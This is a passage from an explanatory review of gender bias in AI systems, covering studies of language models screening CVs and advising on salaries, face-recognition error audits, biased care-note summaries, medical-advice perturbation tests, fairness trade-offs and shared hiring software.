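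The women's CVs more often stressed friendliness, helpfulness to colleagues and willingness to take on extra duties, the kind of work that rarely leads to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still tell from the wording, in 81% of cases, whether a model had written a CV for a woman or a man. That figure measures how gendered the models' writing was and, as Bot Mutiny points out, doesn't show how easily an employer could guess a real applicant's gender. The differences shrank when the researchers supplied details of the candidate's education and experience, presumably because the models had less to invent. In the earlier study of age, the prompts that led ChatGPT to give women shorter careers also left it to invent the candidate's background.

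Women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's in occupations where women hold under 10% of the jobs, and higher by a similar amount where women hold over 80%. Across all 98 occupations, the gaps nearly cancelled out. Part of the difference came from the wording of the CVs and part from the stated gender, since models gave the same document a different score when the researchers changed "woman" to "man". A woman who applies for a mostly male job could therefore be at a disadvantage both when a model writes her CV and when a model scores it.

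A small difference in average scores can greatly change how many people pass a cut-off. Suppose men's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, and the employer interviews everyone above 85. About 15.9% of the men pass. If women's average is 2.7% lower, at about 73, with the same spread, only 11.5% of them pass. The two-point difference reduces women's chance of an interview by more than a quarter.

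In the researchers' own simulation of hiring, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen in occupations with under 10% women. How serious that gap is depends on how many men pass. The women's selection rate would be 90% of the men's if half the men passed, but 68% if 15% did, which is well below the four-fifths threshold in the US guidelines.

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models also recommended on average 1.6% less pay for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially wide pay gap, the difference reached about $186.

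A bias that averages zero across jobs can still harm some applicants more than others. Most women in nursing and most men in engineering apply for jobs in which their own gender has the advantage. The bias harms people who apply for jobs dominated by the other gender, such as a woman applying to be an electrician or a man applying to teach in a nursery. If employers acted on such scores, they would help to keep women and men in the kinds of jobs they already hold.

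In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School notes that the differences found in the study are small and far below the real pay gap, but that software could apply them to thousands or millions of applications. He also thinks that gaps cancelling each other out explain why earlier studies disagreed, which can be checked against those studies.

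### Most tests favour women

The simplest test is to have a model choose between two candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs for 70 occupations. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's, and each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. Women won 56.9% of 30,690 decisions.

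Each CV had a woman's name once and a man's name once, so women would have won exactly half the comparisons if names made no difference. They won 56.9%, which means that pairs in which the woman won both times outnumbered those in which the man won both times by about 14 in every 100 (2 × 56.9 − 100 = 13.8). All 22 models favoured women to a statistically significant degree. However, the order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender, since the models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time.

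Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, asked each of 29 models to make 70,800 choices between job candidates across 177 US occupations. The candidates differed in qualifications as well as gender, which let the researchers estimate how much each affected a model's choices. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, or about 53 women for every 47 men. An extra year of education had roughly the same effect as being a woman.

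An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs, one at a time, from 0 to 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). All five gave women higher scores than men. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was only 0.45 points, but with a pass mark of 80, white women would have been 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

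Black men did worst in that study. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored them 0.30 points lower than white men with the same qualifications, and comparing only women with men would have missed this. Later tests haven't reproduced this pattern. Wang and colleagues found advantages for both women and Black candidates, with no significant extra effect for candidates who were both.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. They used 6,007 real adverts for entry-level jobs and gave each of 13 models 48,048 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was a man's or a woman's. The gender gap in such a test is

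gap = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

where *b* is the number of pairs in which only the man got a yes, *c* the number in which only the woman did, and *N* the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, this was (1,750 − 827) / 48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. Ten of the 12 later models significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. Even for GPT-3.5, the name changed the decision in only about 5% of pairs.

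Several other studies have found that models slightly favour women. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found this when they altered application materials to imply a different gender or race. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and judged her more qualified. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which studies a Japanese setting, describes scoring in favour of women as widespread across current models. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested automated CV screening with synthetic data and concluded that each setting needs its own fairness assessment.

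The main exception is a study by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025). They used 332,044 real job adverts and had several mid-sized open-source models choose between an equally qualified man and woman for an interview. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

| Study | What the model had to do | How it learned the gender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automating inequality?* | Score CVs | Mainly a direct statement | Almost no gap on average, with opposite gaps in mostly male and mostly female jobs |
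| VoxDev | Score one CV | Name | All five models favour women |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to one candidate | Name | GPT-3.5 favours men; ten of 12 later models favour women |
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Name | Women win 56.9% of the time |
| Wang and colleagues | Choose between two CVs | Direct statement | Post-trained models pick women 13% more often |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose a man or a woman for an advert | Direct statement | Most models favour men |

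### Why the studies disagree

Carrasco Farré attributes the direction of the measured bias to the mix of occupations tested. If a model marks women down by 2.7% in mostly male jobs and up by 2.7% in mostly female ones, the average gap will be 1.6% against women when 80% of the jobs tested are mostly male. If 80% are mostly female, the same model will appear to favour women by 1.6%.

A simple formula separates the average from the stereotype:

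gap = *a* + *b* × (*w* − 50)

Here *w* is the percentage of women in an occupation, *a* is the gap in an occupation that is half women, and *b* is how fast the gap moves in women's favour as their share rises. The mix of occupations could explain the whole disagreement only if *a* were about the same in every study.

*Automating inequality?* found gaps of about equal size in opposite directions for mostly male and mostly female jobs, so they roughly cancel out. In Rozado's test, however, women came out ahead in all 70 occupations, so no selection of those jobs would have produced an average in favour of men. The lead wasn't statistically significant for carpenters. An and colleagues also found that the advantage for women persisted from mostly male to mostly female jobs.

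The studies agree more about *b*. In Rozado's results, women's share of an occupation correlated at 0.48 with how often models chose the woman. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that women got fewer callbacks in mostly male occupations and more in those associated with women, although the models they tested favoured men overall. Three studies with different averages therefore found the same stereotype. Wang and colleagues are a partial exception. In the models they tested, the preference for women grew with the job's pay, and they report no comparable link with women's share of the occupation.

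The size of the gap depends on how strongly a CV signals gender. When Rozado added a line stating the candidate's gender to CVs that already had names, women's share of wins rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. When he replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced which candidate got which label, women won half the time. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report from a US think tank, also found that deleting the gender field but keeping the names reduced women's advantage without removing it.

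The way gender is signalled can't explain why models favour men in some studies and women in others. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi stated the candidate's gender, as did Wang and colleagues, but their results were opposite. When names replaced stated gender in the PNAS study, five of the six models still recommended less pay for women in occupations with a wide pay gap, and only GPT 5.4 recommended more.

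Asking for a choice makes a gap look much larger than asking for scores does. Rozado shows this most clearly, because he used the same CVs and models for both. When the models rated CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's CVs averaged higher, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference wasn't significant for any single model. If two CVs both deserve an 8, a very slight preference is enough to settle every choice between them, but it hardly changes either score. A slight preference can also produce a large gap in Bai and colleagues' word-association test.

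An employer should therefore care whether its software makes the model choose between candidates. But the format explains only the size of the gender gap in these studies, not its direction. In the three studies that forced a choice, the models favoured women in two and men in the third.

Gao and colleagues prefer the model's age as the explanation. In their results, OpenAI's models go from favouring men in 2023 to showing no gap in 2026. But the only 2023 model they tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which An and colleagues found favoured women. The two teams may have used different versions of it, and they asked different questions. One asked for a yes or no for entry-level jobs at large companies, and the other asked for a score. If changing the question can reverse a single model's result, that result can't establish a historical trend.

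The later models show no clear trend either. Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, favoured women most, and the six models in the PNAS study, all newer, showed almost no average gap. That would fit a gradual move towards neutrality, except that Wang and colleagues found a clear advantage for women in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Nobody has run all these tests on old and new models from several companies, so it is hard to separate differences between models from differences between experiments.

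The information the models were given may matter more than any of this. Most of the studies supplied a CV or profile, while Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi supplied a job advert and two candidates who differed only in gender. With no experience or skills to compare, a model can rely only on what it associates with the job. The wording of the advert can add to the effect. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Sivakaminathan and Musi found that adverts in mostly male fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this framing when it judged candidates.

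Whether the decision helps or harms the person chosen may also matter. In the Manhattan Institute's experiments, most models picked women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans, but came close to parity when they had to pick someone to lay off, evict or blame for a failed project. A model with a general preference for women would have picked men more often in those cases.

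### What post-training changes

Several researchers suspect that post-training causes the preference for women. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias may be responsible, and An and colleagues say those efforts may have overcompensated. Gao and colleagues interpret their results the same way. All three groups are inferring the cause from finished models, and Rozado treats it as an open question.

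Wang and colleagues compared each of ten of their models with its version from before post-training. The advantage for women was 396% larger after post-training.

The change is smaller than that percentage suggests. Post-training added 0.101 to women's advantage of roughly 0.025 on the log-odds scale. Given a man and a woman who are otherwise equal, the earlier versions would pick the woman about 50.6% of the time and the post-trained ones about 53.2%.

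Qualifications explained almost none of the earlier versions' choices, because a model trained only to continue text doesn't reliably follow an instruction to compare two CVs. Post-training made the models respond more strongly to everything in the CVs. The weight they gave to the various qualifications grew to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier size, while the weight they gave to being a woman grew to about five times. Relative to qualifications, gender therefore became between a tenth and a half more important. Much of the gender effect's overall growth may come from the models learning to do the task.

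In this experiment, post-training increased a lean towards women that the models already had. The earlier versions of the ten models didn't favour men on average, so the usual account, in which post-training reversed a bias towards men, doesn't fit these results. A reversal might still have happened in older models or in particular occupations.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the reason inside the models. In Olmo 3, a model with public training data, changing a candidate's stated gender from male to female shifted the model towards choosing that candidate more after post-training than before it. About 5.8% of the safety examples in the post-training data mention gender, and some of them argue for women's equal standing, so the data is a plausible cause. A proper test would retrain the model without those examples, which the researchers didn't do.

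After post-training, the models gave women more credit than men for the same skills and experience. But when a CV listed no work experience, post-training made them mark women down more than men. A woman at the start of her career may therefore benefit less than the averages suggest. This penalty may also explain why the models that saw only an advert favoured men, though nobody has tested that link.

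Human recruiters also slightly favor women. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications, and women received 4% more positive replies than men. The models' gap is about three times as large, but the two aren't directly comparable. The models had to choose between two candidates, which enlarges a gap, while the employers could answer both applicants or neither.

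Gao and colleagues argue that a preference for women violates equal treatment just as a preference for men does. Such a preference is also a poor way to offset disadvantages women face elsewhere, because no employer chose it and it varies with the order of two CVs, the wording of a question or the presence of a gender field. It may also do nothing for women in the jobs where they are rarest.

### Lower pay for the same candidate

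The results on pay are more consistent and show a bias against women. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), a study from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested what models tell people who are about to negotiate a job offer. It ran 86,000 queries in two experiments.

To imitate ordinary use, the team based the first experiment's prompts on those of professionals who had tried an AI negotiation coach in executive courses. Each imaginary user was a woman or a man, aged 35 or 45, who worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. Across 6,000 open-ended answers, the recommended salary averaged $2,408 more for men, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

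In the second experiment, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and indicated gender only through first names and pronouns. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. All four recommended a higher salary for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. The average gap was $5,820, but the researchers advise against relying on it because the models differ so much.

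Small differences in starting salary add up because raises are usually percentages of salary. If a woman asked for and got the salary a model recommended, even Llama's gap would cost her about $18,000 over ten years with raises of 3% a year.

The models also advised women and men to ask for different things. In the first experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave were in advice to women. Advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of shares in the company. In the second experiment, each model ranked the same 25 items by priority. The odds that remote work ranked higher were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, while the odds that shares ranked higher were about 0.6 times as great. Only the ranking of wellness programmes did not differ significantly between women and men.

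Born and colleagues then had 500 American adults rate how strongly each item belongs to the traditional breadwinner or caregiver role. The more an item suggested caregiving, the less the models tended to stress it for men relative to women, with a correlation of −0.71.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to a person who has revealed nothing about herself is discrimination, even when the average is accurate. The models' advice could be defended as a prediction of what users want, since women may on average care more about flexible hours, but Born and colleagues point out that the prompts contained nothing about children or preferences. A woman who wants to work from home can say so, but if she doesn't mention it, she has no way of knowing that the model would have told a man with her job more about shares. The defence is weaker still for the salary itself, because few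 people who ask for help with a negotiation want a lower salary.

Some models that recommend lower pay for women are no less likely to hire them. GPT-5.4-mini showed no gender gap in callbacks in Gao and colleagues' study, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women, yet both recommended lower salaries for women in the Harvard and MIT study. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* also found that a model was more likely to hire the woman and rated her as better qualified, but recommended paying her less.

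This may be because the two questions draw on different parts of a model's training. Post-training has probably covered choices between a man and a woman, because they look like tests of discrimination. A salary question looks factual, so the model may answer it from its training text, in which women earn less. Born and colleagues can't confirm this, because their experiments could not show whether the difference arose in pretraining, post-training or the way the models generate answers. Whatever the cause, an audit that covers only interview decisions would miss the salary bias.

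### Between a test score and a job

None of these experiments followed real applicants through a hiring process. The PNAS study simulated its hiring decisions, and the salary study didn't test whether users would follow the advice. A recruiter may overrule a model's ranking or never look past its top ten, and an applicant may rewrite a CV the model drafted. Employers also tend to use commercial software that adds its own instructions and filters to the model, and the gender gaps in such products may be quite different.

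To isolate gender, researchers use artificial candidates who are otherwise equal, and Rozado points out that his CVs were closely matched in quality. Real applicants usually differ more, which leaves gender less influence on the choice, so a preference that decides 14 in 100 pairs of equal candidates would decide fewer pairs of real ones. It would matter most at the end of the process, when an employer has narrowed the field to a few similar finalists.

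Real CVs also differ by gender in ways that a swapped name doesn't capture, such as employment gaps and wording. The tests are mostly American and in English, compare only women with men, and use particular versions of models that companies update often. Gao and colleagues turned off the reasoning that some newer models do before they answer, and asked for a one-word answer. Recruiters may not use the models this way, although Rozado found no consistent difference between reasoning models and others.

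Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, argue that the most pronounced effect of language models on hiring may be on who applies. Women may stay away if they expect a model to judge them unfairly, or apply if they expect it to be fairer than a manager. Either response would change the mix of applicants before the model scores anyone, and comparisons of identical CVs cannot detect that change.

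An employer could answer most of these questions by randomly assigning applications to a language model or to recruiters for screening, then tracking the candidates' offers, pay and performance. Cowgill ran a trial of this kind with an older algorithm for hiring software engineers. The studies described here examine only the model's answers.

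## Testing that misses gaps and use that widens them

Developers normally test a system before releasing it, and a thorough test would catch most of the faults described so far. Many tests miss them because they average results over everybody or use examples as lopsided as the training data. After release, users can also widen a small gap.

### What an overall score leaves out

A 2022 study tested software that assessed people's mental health from data on their mobile phones. Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, gives its accuracy as 78.57% overall, 87.16% for men and 71.31% for women. The software was wrong about 29% of the women and 13% of the men, a gap the overall figure does not show. The sample was small, so the true gap may be quite different.

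Dividing one accuracy by the other doesn't reveal much either. The software's error rate was 2.2 times as high for women as for men, but its accuracy for women was 82% of its accuracy for men, which sounds tolerable to anyone used to the four-fifths rule. This ratio becomes more misleading as models improve. If accuracy is 98% for women and 99% for men, the ratio is 0.99, but the error rate for women is still twice as high. An average over many tasks can also hide gaps, as the near-zero average in the PNAS study of CVs did.

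A skewed benchmark can lead developers to choose the worse model. Suppose model A misclassifies 1% of lighter-skinned faces and 20% of darker-skinned ones, while model B misclassifies 4% of each group. If 86.2% of the faces in the benchmark are lighter-skinned, A's error rate is 3.6% and B's is 4%, so the developers pick A. With equal numbers of lighter and darker faces, A's error rate would be 10.5%.

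### Gender Shades and what followed

The 86.2% in that example comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which found that lighter-skinned people made up that share of one well-known face benchmark, Adience, and 79.6% of another, IJB-A. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test gender classification software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

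*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) recounts that the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The 34.7% came from IBM's software, which was correct for 88% of faces overall. Its error rates for all women and for all darker-skinned people were each a little over 20%, so an audit that checked gender and skin colour separately would have missed the worst of the problem.

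The three companies updated their software and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). But when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit, they added Amazon, whose software misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Public criticism had apparently led the companies criticized to improve their products but had little effect on the rest of the industry.

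These error rates are now dated, and they concern software that guesses gender. Today's most systematic testing covers face recognition, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US standards institute NIST with figures last updated in March 2025, compares two kinds of error by age, sex and race. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same woman, which might lock her out of her phone. A false positive matches her with somebody else, which might let a stranger unlock her phone or send the police to the wrong house.

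Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) had already measured both false positives and false negatives in a large NIST report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. In a passage that Explore AI Ethics (2019) quotes, they report more false positives for women than for men across algorithms and datasets, although race had a larger effect. Gaps in false negatives are harder to interpret because they depend strongly on image quality, so poor lighting or a badly placed camera may partly explain them.

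Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic gaps are shrinking in the newest algorithms NIST tests for a related task, guessing a person's age. However, even a table of results by sex and race can miss some failures. *CIFA* (2026) warns that some arise only when a personal characteristic coincides with something else in the picture.

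### The same care record for Mr Smith and Mrs Smith

A tester can mark a face classifier's answer right or wrong, but a summary of a patient's notes has no single correct version, so researchers often use a swap test instead. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied one to the kind of notes social workers read when deciding how much help somebody needs.

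Rickman took 617 descriptions of the needs of older people, aged 82 on average, from a London council's records. He used Meta's Llama 3 to correct the spelling and punctuation, then to rewrite each description for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". He discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and the other two models from 2019.

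Both versions of the notes contained the same facts, so the summaries should have mentioned health equally often. The table shows word counts for three themes.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

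Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health for men and 8% more on mental health. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma also wrote "unable" 373 times about men and 276 times about women, and "disabled" 18 times about men and once about women. It often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") but began a man's by describing the man.

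Some pairs of summaries differ far more than the averages. In one pair, the man had a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, while the woman with the same notes was "independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another, Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but reduced the woman's to "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked whether the models had invented the men's diagnoses and found only 18 invented medical terms in all the summaries, so the differences came mostly from Gemma leaving out facts about women.

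In Cho's account of the result, Gemma described women's physical complaints as anxiety and emotional sensitivity. Rickman's counts don't support that, since Gemma wrote more about mental health when the patient was a man.

Rickman had planned to use three programs that score how positive a text is, but one of them turned out to be biased too. It gave different scores to the original notes and their swapped versions before any model had summarised them, so he dropped it. Without this check, a tester might have blamed the language models for the scoring program's bias.

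Rickman didn't test whether social workers would give women less care after reading Gemma's summaries. Gemma and Llama 3 were both small models that newer models have since overtaken, and Llama 3 may have had an advantage because it was used to prepare the notes. The contrast still matters to a council choosing software, because two models released in the same year produced such different results from the same records.

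### When extra spaces change the advice

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested language models that advise patients directly. They started with messages to cancer doctors and health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that affect only one sex. They then changed the messages in nine ways that did not alter the medical facts, including swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding typing errors or extra spaces, and making the language more dramatic. Four models, including GPT-4, advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or be given a resource such as a laboratory test.

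A model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the researchers measured that variation and subtracted it. After that correction, swapping gender changed the advice about managing at home in 7.8% of cases, dramatic language changed it in 12.9%, and extra spaces changed it in 6.4%.

A tester who changed only the gender would have found that 7.8% of the answers changed and might have blamed gender bias for all of it, even though changes in spacing altered nearly as many answers. Testers should therefore include a meaningless change for comparison and check whether the answers move in one direction.

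After the researchers added spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. With most of the changes, the models were also more likely to tell women than men not to see a clinician when they should have seen one. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* points out that a test of overall accuracy probably wouldn't catch the worst of these errors, because it counts an unnecessary appointment the same as a missed serious illness.

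Removing gender from the messages did not remove the gaps. The researchers asked each model to guess the patient's gender from the remaining text, and in many of the tests the patients it classified as women got worse advice. Lenders and employers who delete gender from their data have the same problem.

Language models wrote some of the altered messages and interpreted the advice, which could have added errors, although a simple program inserted the spaces. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes in gender or style altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

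Most published tests find some bias. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, 15 of 16 studies reported gender bias. That count probably exaggerates how common bias is, because a study that finds a gap is easier to publish than one that doesn't.

### What a swap test cannot detect

A system can pass a swap test and still fail women. In the earlier blood marker example, a cut-off of 45 for everybody missed 7% of ill men and half of ill women. Changing "female" to "male" on a patient's record would never change the result, because the rule ignores gender. The rule misses more women because their marker levels are lower, and a swap test doesn't change those levels.

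For the same reason, swap tests miss any other differences between real women and men, such as how they describe chest pain. Some records can't be swapped at all. Rickman had to remove notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, so the test doesn't measure how the models summarise them, and a careless summary may do the most harm in these cases.

A difference between a model's outputs for a man and a woman isn't always a fault. The patient's sex should affect the output if the disease is much more common in men. One solution is to write cases in which sex shouldn't matter. This makes any difference easier to interpret, but it limits the test to conditions for which the right answer is the same for both sexes. Clinicians wrote such cases for *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), rather than using published ones, which may be in a model's training data.

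### Why one score can't satisfy every measure

Comparing error rates for real women and men avoids these limits but has a mathematical one. Suppose 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men have a disease, and a model gives each person a high or low score. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 10% of people with a low score are ill. The score is then equally calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same chance of illness for women and men.

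| | 100 women | 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 20, of whom 12 are ill | 60, of whom 36 are ill |
| Low score | 80, of whom 8 are ill | 40, of whom 4 are ill |
| Ill people missed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Healthy people flagged | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

The model misses ill women at four times the rate it misses ill men, but its developers can truthfully say that a high score means the same thing for both.

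The hospital could lower women's false-negative rate to 10% by also flagging 60 of the 80 women with low scores, chosen at random. On average, that would catch six more ill women but flag 62 of the 80 healthy women. A flagged woman would then have a 22.5% chance of being ill and a flagged man a 60% chance, so doctors would have good reason to take a woman's result less seriously.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why no cleverer adjustment can avoid this. If *p* is the share of a group who are ill, *m* the share of ill people missed and *v* the share of flagged people who really are ill, then

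false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Of *N* people, the model correctly flags *pN*(1 − *m*). Multiplying by (1 − *v*)/*v* gives the number of healthy people it flags, and dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* healthy people gives the false-alarm rate. If *v* and *m* are the same for women and men but *p* differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too, unless the model never raises a false alarm or catches nobody. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

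This may explain part of the gap between women and men in X-ray models, for instance. It also means that a model can be calibrated and still have unequal error rates, so an auditor has to decide whether calibration or equal error rates matter more. Missing ill women is probably worse than alarming healthy ones when the next step is a cheap follow-up test, but it may not be when the next step is risky surgery.

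But testers should check whether the rates really differ before accepting the conflict as unavoidable. If doctors overlook the disease in women, the real figure might be 40 in 100 for both sexes, and the difference in the table would come from faulty labels.

### Reviewers who follow a biased recommendation

Companies often answer worries about bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That helps only if the person sometimes disagrees with the software. Suppose a model prefers the man in 60 of 100 evenly matched pairs, and a recruiter follows it 80% of the time and otherwise picks men and women equally often. The recruiter will pick 58 men, so human review removes two of the ten men the model chose beyond an even split.

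In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people follow biased AI advice when 528 participants chose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The experiment studied race rather than gender, and participants weren't filling real jobs, so professional recruiters might follow a preference for men more or less often.

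Other evidence suggests that people underestimate the effect. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which algorithmic recommendations influenced recruiters more than the recruiters admitted. Irlenbusch and colleagues also cite a study in which managers who overruled hiring recommendations tended to recruit less productive workers, so simply telling recruiters to overrule the software more often could make hiring worse.

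People also follow good advice. In a field study by Avery and colleagues, also cited there, human evaluators who could see applicants' names scored women lower than men. The gap closed when the evaluators also saw an AI system's scores. A recommendation therefore widens or narrows the gap depending on whether it is more or less biased than the person reading it.

People who trust an AI system too much can disregard plain evidence that it is wrong. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a false face-recognition match and held her for 11 hours. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not, so a person could have corrected the error by watching it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine such wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026,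 too few to compare women with men.

### Who applies when AI does the assessing

Irlenbusch and colleagues tested whether AI assessment changes who applies by having 1,191 people in Britain write short applications for an imaginary job adding numbers. Each person could take a guaranteed £4, or apply and receive £16 if an evaluator ranked them first of four and nothing otherwise. On average, applying earned more than the guaranteed £4 for anyone with more than a 25% chance of coming first. Everyone made this choice once for each of four kinds of evaluator.

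| Who evaluates | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A person who sees GPT-4o's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, which sees a person's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Replacing the person with GPT-4o put off 4.6% of all the women and 3.2% of all the men. The researchers conclude that the effect is stronger for women, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In this sample, women's share of the applicants would have fallen only from 49.7% to 48.6%.

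Most of the drop in applications came from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. The women among them received the best scores of any group when GPT-4o evaluated alone, yet only 19% of these women applied to be evaluated this way, compared with 50% of the women who had chosen to compete. Those who had avoided competition underestimated their chances, and an employer would have lost some of its strongest candidates. Telling participants whether the evaluator would know their gender made no difference.

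Avery and colleagues found the opposite in real hiring for technology jobs, where the prospect of an AI assessment more than doubled women's share of the top applicants. Many of those women believed AI would be less prejudiced than a person. Women who expect sexism from recruiters have something to gain from being assessed by software, but participants adding numbers online may not have expected sexism at all. The employer's reputation may therefore matter as much as the technology.

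### One supplier, many employers

When several employers use the same software, an applicant it rates poorly may be rejected by all of them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and then recommended whom to consider. For the average position, it recommended 58% of applicants, and the rest were unlikely to advance.

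The study's main result is that no racial group fell below the four-fifths threshold across all jobs combined, but when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

The results for gender are mostly reassuring. The software recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men. It had an adverse impact on women in 17 positions (1.75%) and on men in one. Under 1% of women's applications went to those 17 positions. But the researchers didn't know the gender of about half the applicants, so they may have missed some cases of adverse impact.

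Results for women also differ greatly by race, which is not visible in the average. Among Black women, 44% of applications went to positions with an adverse impact on them, compared with 35% among Black men and under 1% among white women. Part of the increase over the average for women comes from the method, which compares each group with the most successful one, and the best rate among eight groups is likely to be higher than the best of two. But the gap between Black and white women is far too large for this to explain.

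The researchers then counted people whom pymetrics rejected for every job they sought. Among those who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The figure would be about 3% if each decision were independent and every position rejected 42% of applicants. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation.

The shared supplier must cause some of these repeated rejections, because 42 of the models served more than one company and pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. But weak applicants would also fail repeatedly if every employer judged them separately. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an older experiment in which rejections by 108 companies looked independent. That experiment used invented applicants with résumés designed to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates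 for everyone to reject. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of how good the real applicants were.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a different objection. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Sharing a tool changes who those ten are. Suppose each tool has a 20% chance of being biased against women. If five employers share one tool, the chance that all five are biased is also 20%. With five separate tools, that chance is 0.03%, but on average one of the five employers is biased either way. Sharing a tool therefore makes outcomes for women more variable, but not worse on average. The study doesn't report whether women were more likely than men to be rejected everywhere.

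### When a model learns from its own choices

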